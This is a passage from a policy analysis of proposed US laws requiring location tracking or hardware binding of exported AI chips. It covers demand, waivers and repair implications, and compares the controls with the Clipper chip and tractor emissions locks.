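Other evidence suggests that demand for American chips survived the dispute. The US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200, the most advanced chip it had permission to ship to China. Approvals are weaker evidence of demand than purchases, but sellers would hardly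 have sought so many licences without expecting customers. Smugglers also take legal risks to supply restricted chips to buyers in China who still want them.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, would block sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China even without tracking. The customers that tracking could drive away are therefore mostly in places such as Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe. They can't avoid tracking by switching from Nvidia to AMD, since the tracking bill covers American chips generally, and few other suppliers could replace those chips at scale. Free monitoring software would also add little to the cost of an accelerator.

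Binding would give foreign buyers a stronger reason than location tracking to switch to other suppliers. A data centre in Malaysia loses little if Washington knows where its chips are, but it could lose its whole business if a foreign regulator refused to authorize a replacement controller. Nobody has measured how many buyers would switch for that reason. The number probably depends on how good the alternatives are by the time bound chips reach the market.

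Huizenga's June amendment addresses the concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements. Commerce must assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. Before granting a waiver, it must find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that other export powers haven't solved the problem of untracked foreign chips. It must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

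The sponsors also claim that verification could increase exports. They argue that if Commerce could trust a shipment to stay in Malaysia, it could approve larger shipments with less paperwork. The 2025 bill stated this hope in its opening section. The June amendment only requires Commerce to report any recommendations for more flexible export rules, and it promises buyers nothing in return for accepting the trackers. A firm commitment to faster licences for tracked chips would be a better test of the claim.

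### Copy protection, repair and the Clipper chip

Few critics have publicly compared these controls with copy protection or parts pairing. The best-known comparison with a consumer product came from Nvidia's Reber, who likened a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected the analogy with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them. State repair laws make much the same distinction when they exempt anti-theft locks that the owner sets.

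Reber also cited the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US government promoted from 1993. Officials held a copy of each chip's key in two parts, which they could combine to listen to a call if they had legal authorization. The chip's weakness was in the part that gave the government access, not in its cipher, Skipjack. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified the key. A checksum of only 16 bits protected that data, so about 65,000 random tries would produce a forgery that another chip accepted. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan.

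The Clipper chip is a useful warning for anyone designing a binding, because the device's owner was the attacker and the state was the main beneficiary. It is a poorer comparison for tracking, because Clipper gave officials access to private conversations, while a location check gives them only a machine's rough location. Buyers of encrypted phones could also choose one without Clipper, but a company that wants thousands of top-end accelerators could not easily avoid tracking.

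The main American repair organizations don't appear to have taken a public position on the Chip Security Act. iFixit has fought to keep data-centre equipment under Colorado's repair law, but tracking software doesn't stop anyone from fitting a new board, so iFixit has little reason to object to the bill.

The attestation option might change that. A company that vouches for its chips must certify that it has continuous and secure control over their operation and disposal, and over repairs that it performs or directly supervises. If Commerce interprets this strictly, companies may stop sending accelerators to independent repairers because they would lose control of the chips during repairs. Binding chips to governing hardware would affect repairers much more directly.

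### Which consumer locks these controls resemble

Accelerators have few buyers, and most are professionals. They can employ people to handle inspections and authorizations, and they can learn the terms before they order, which few car buyers do with immobilizers. Some may welcome a control that makes stolen equipment traceable, just as one company that bought HPE servers wanted AMD's processor lock.

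A small industry is also good at lobbying. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from the previous defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at Huang's hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. Phone makers also tried to narrow repair laws, but they had to argue against their own customers, whereas Nvidia's foreign customers want fewer restrictions, as Nvidia does.

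The bill's security purpose has helped its sponsors most, as security helped phone makers who wanted to lock fingerprint sensors. The threat of American chips helping the Chinese military persuaded members of both parties, and no one on the House committee voted against the bill.

Emissions shutdowns on tractors are the closest precedent for controls on AI chips, because both benefit the state rather than the owner. Officials eventually relented because the shutdowns kept farmers from working. Tracking chips avoids this problem, since a failed check doesn't stop any work. Binding them to governing hardware would bring the problem back, particularly if a data centre had to wait days for a regulator to enrol a spare part.

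Unlike the farmers affected by parts pairing, the owners of controlled chips would mostly be foreign. The June amendment's requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so they would affect American operators only in their data centres abroad, where American companies could vouch for their own chips, which is easier than undergoing an inspection. Foreign operators have no representatives in Congress, which makes the control easier to pass. But their governments can object on their behalf, and China responded to the prospect of tracking by discouraging chip purchases.

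Foster wants to go further than the current bill. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce legislation requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. His proposal would be much closer to the designs in which an accelerator depends on a regulator's signature, and the unanimous committee vote for tracking is poor evidence of how it would fare. If the licences also applied to data centres in the United States, American cloud companies would face the shutdowns themselves and could complain to the legislators who had voted for the licences.
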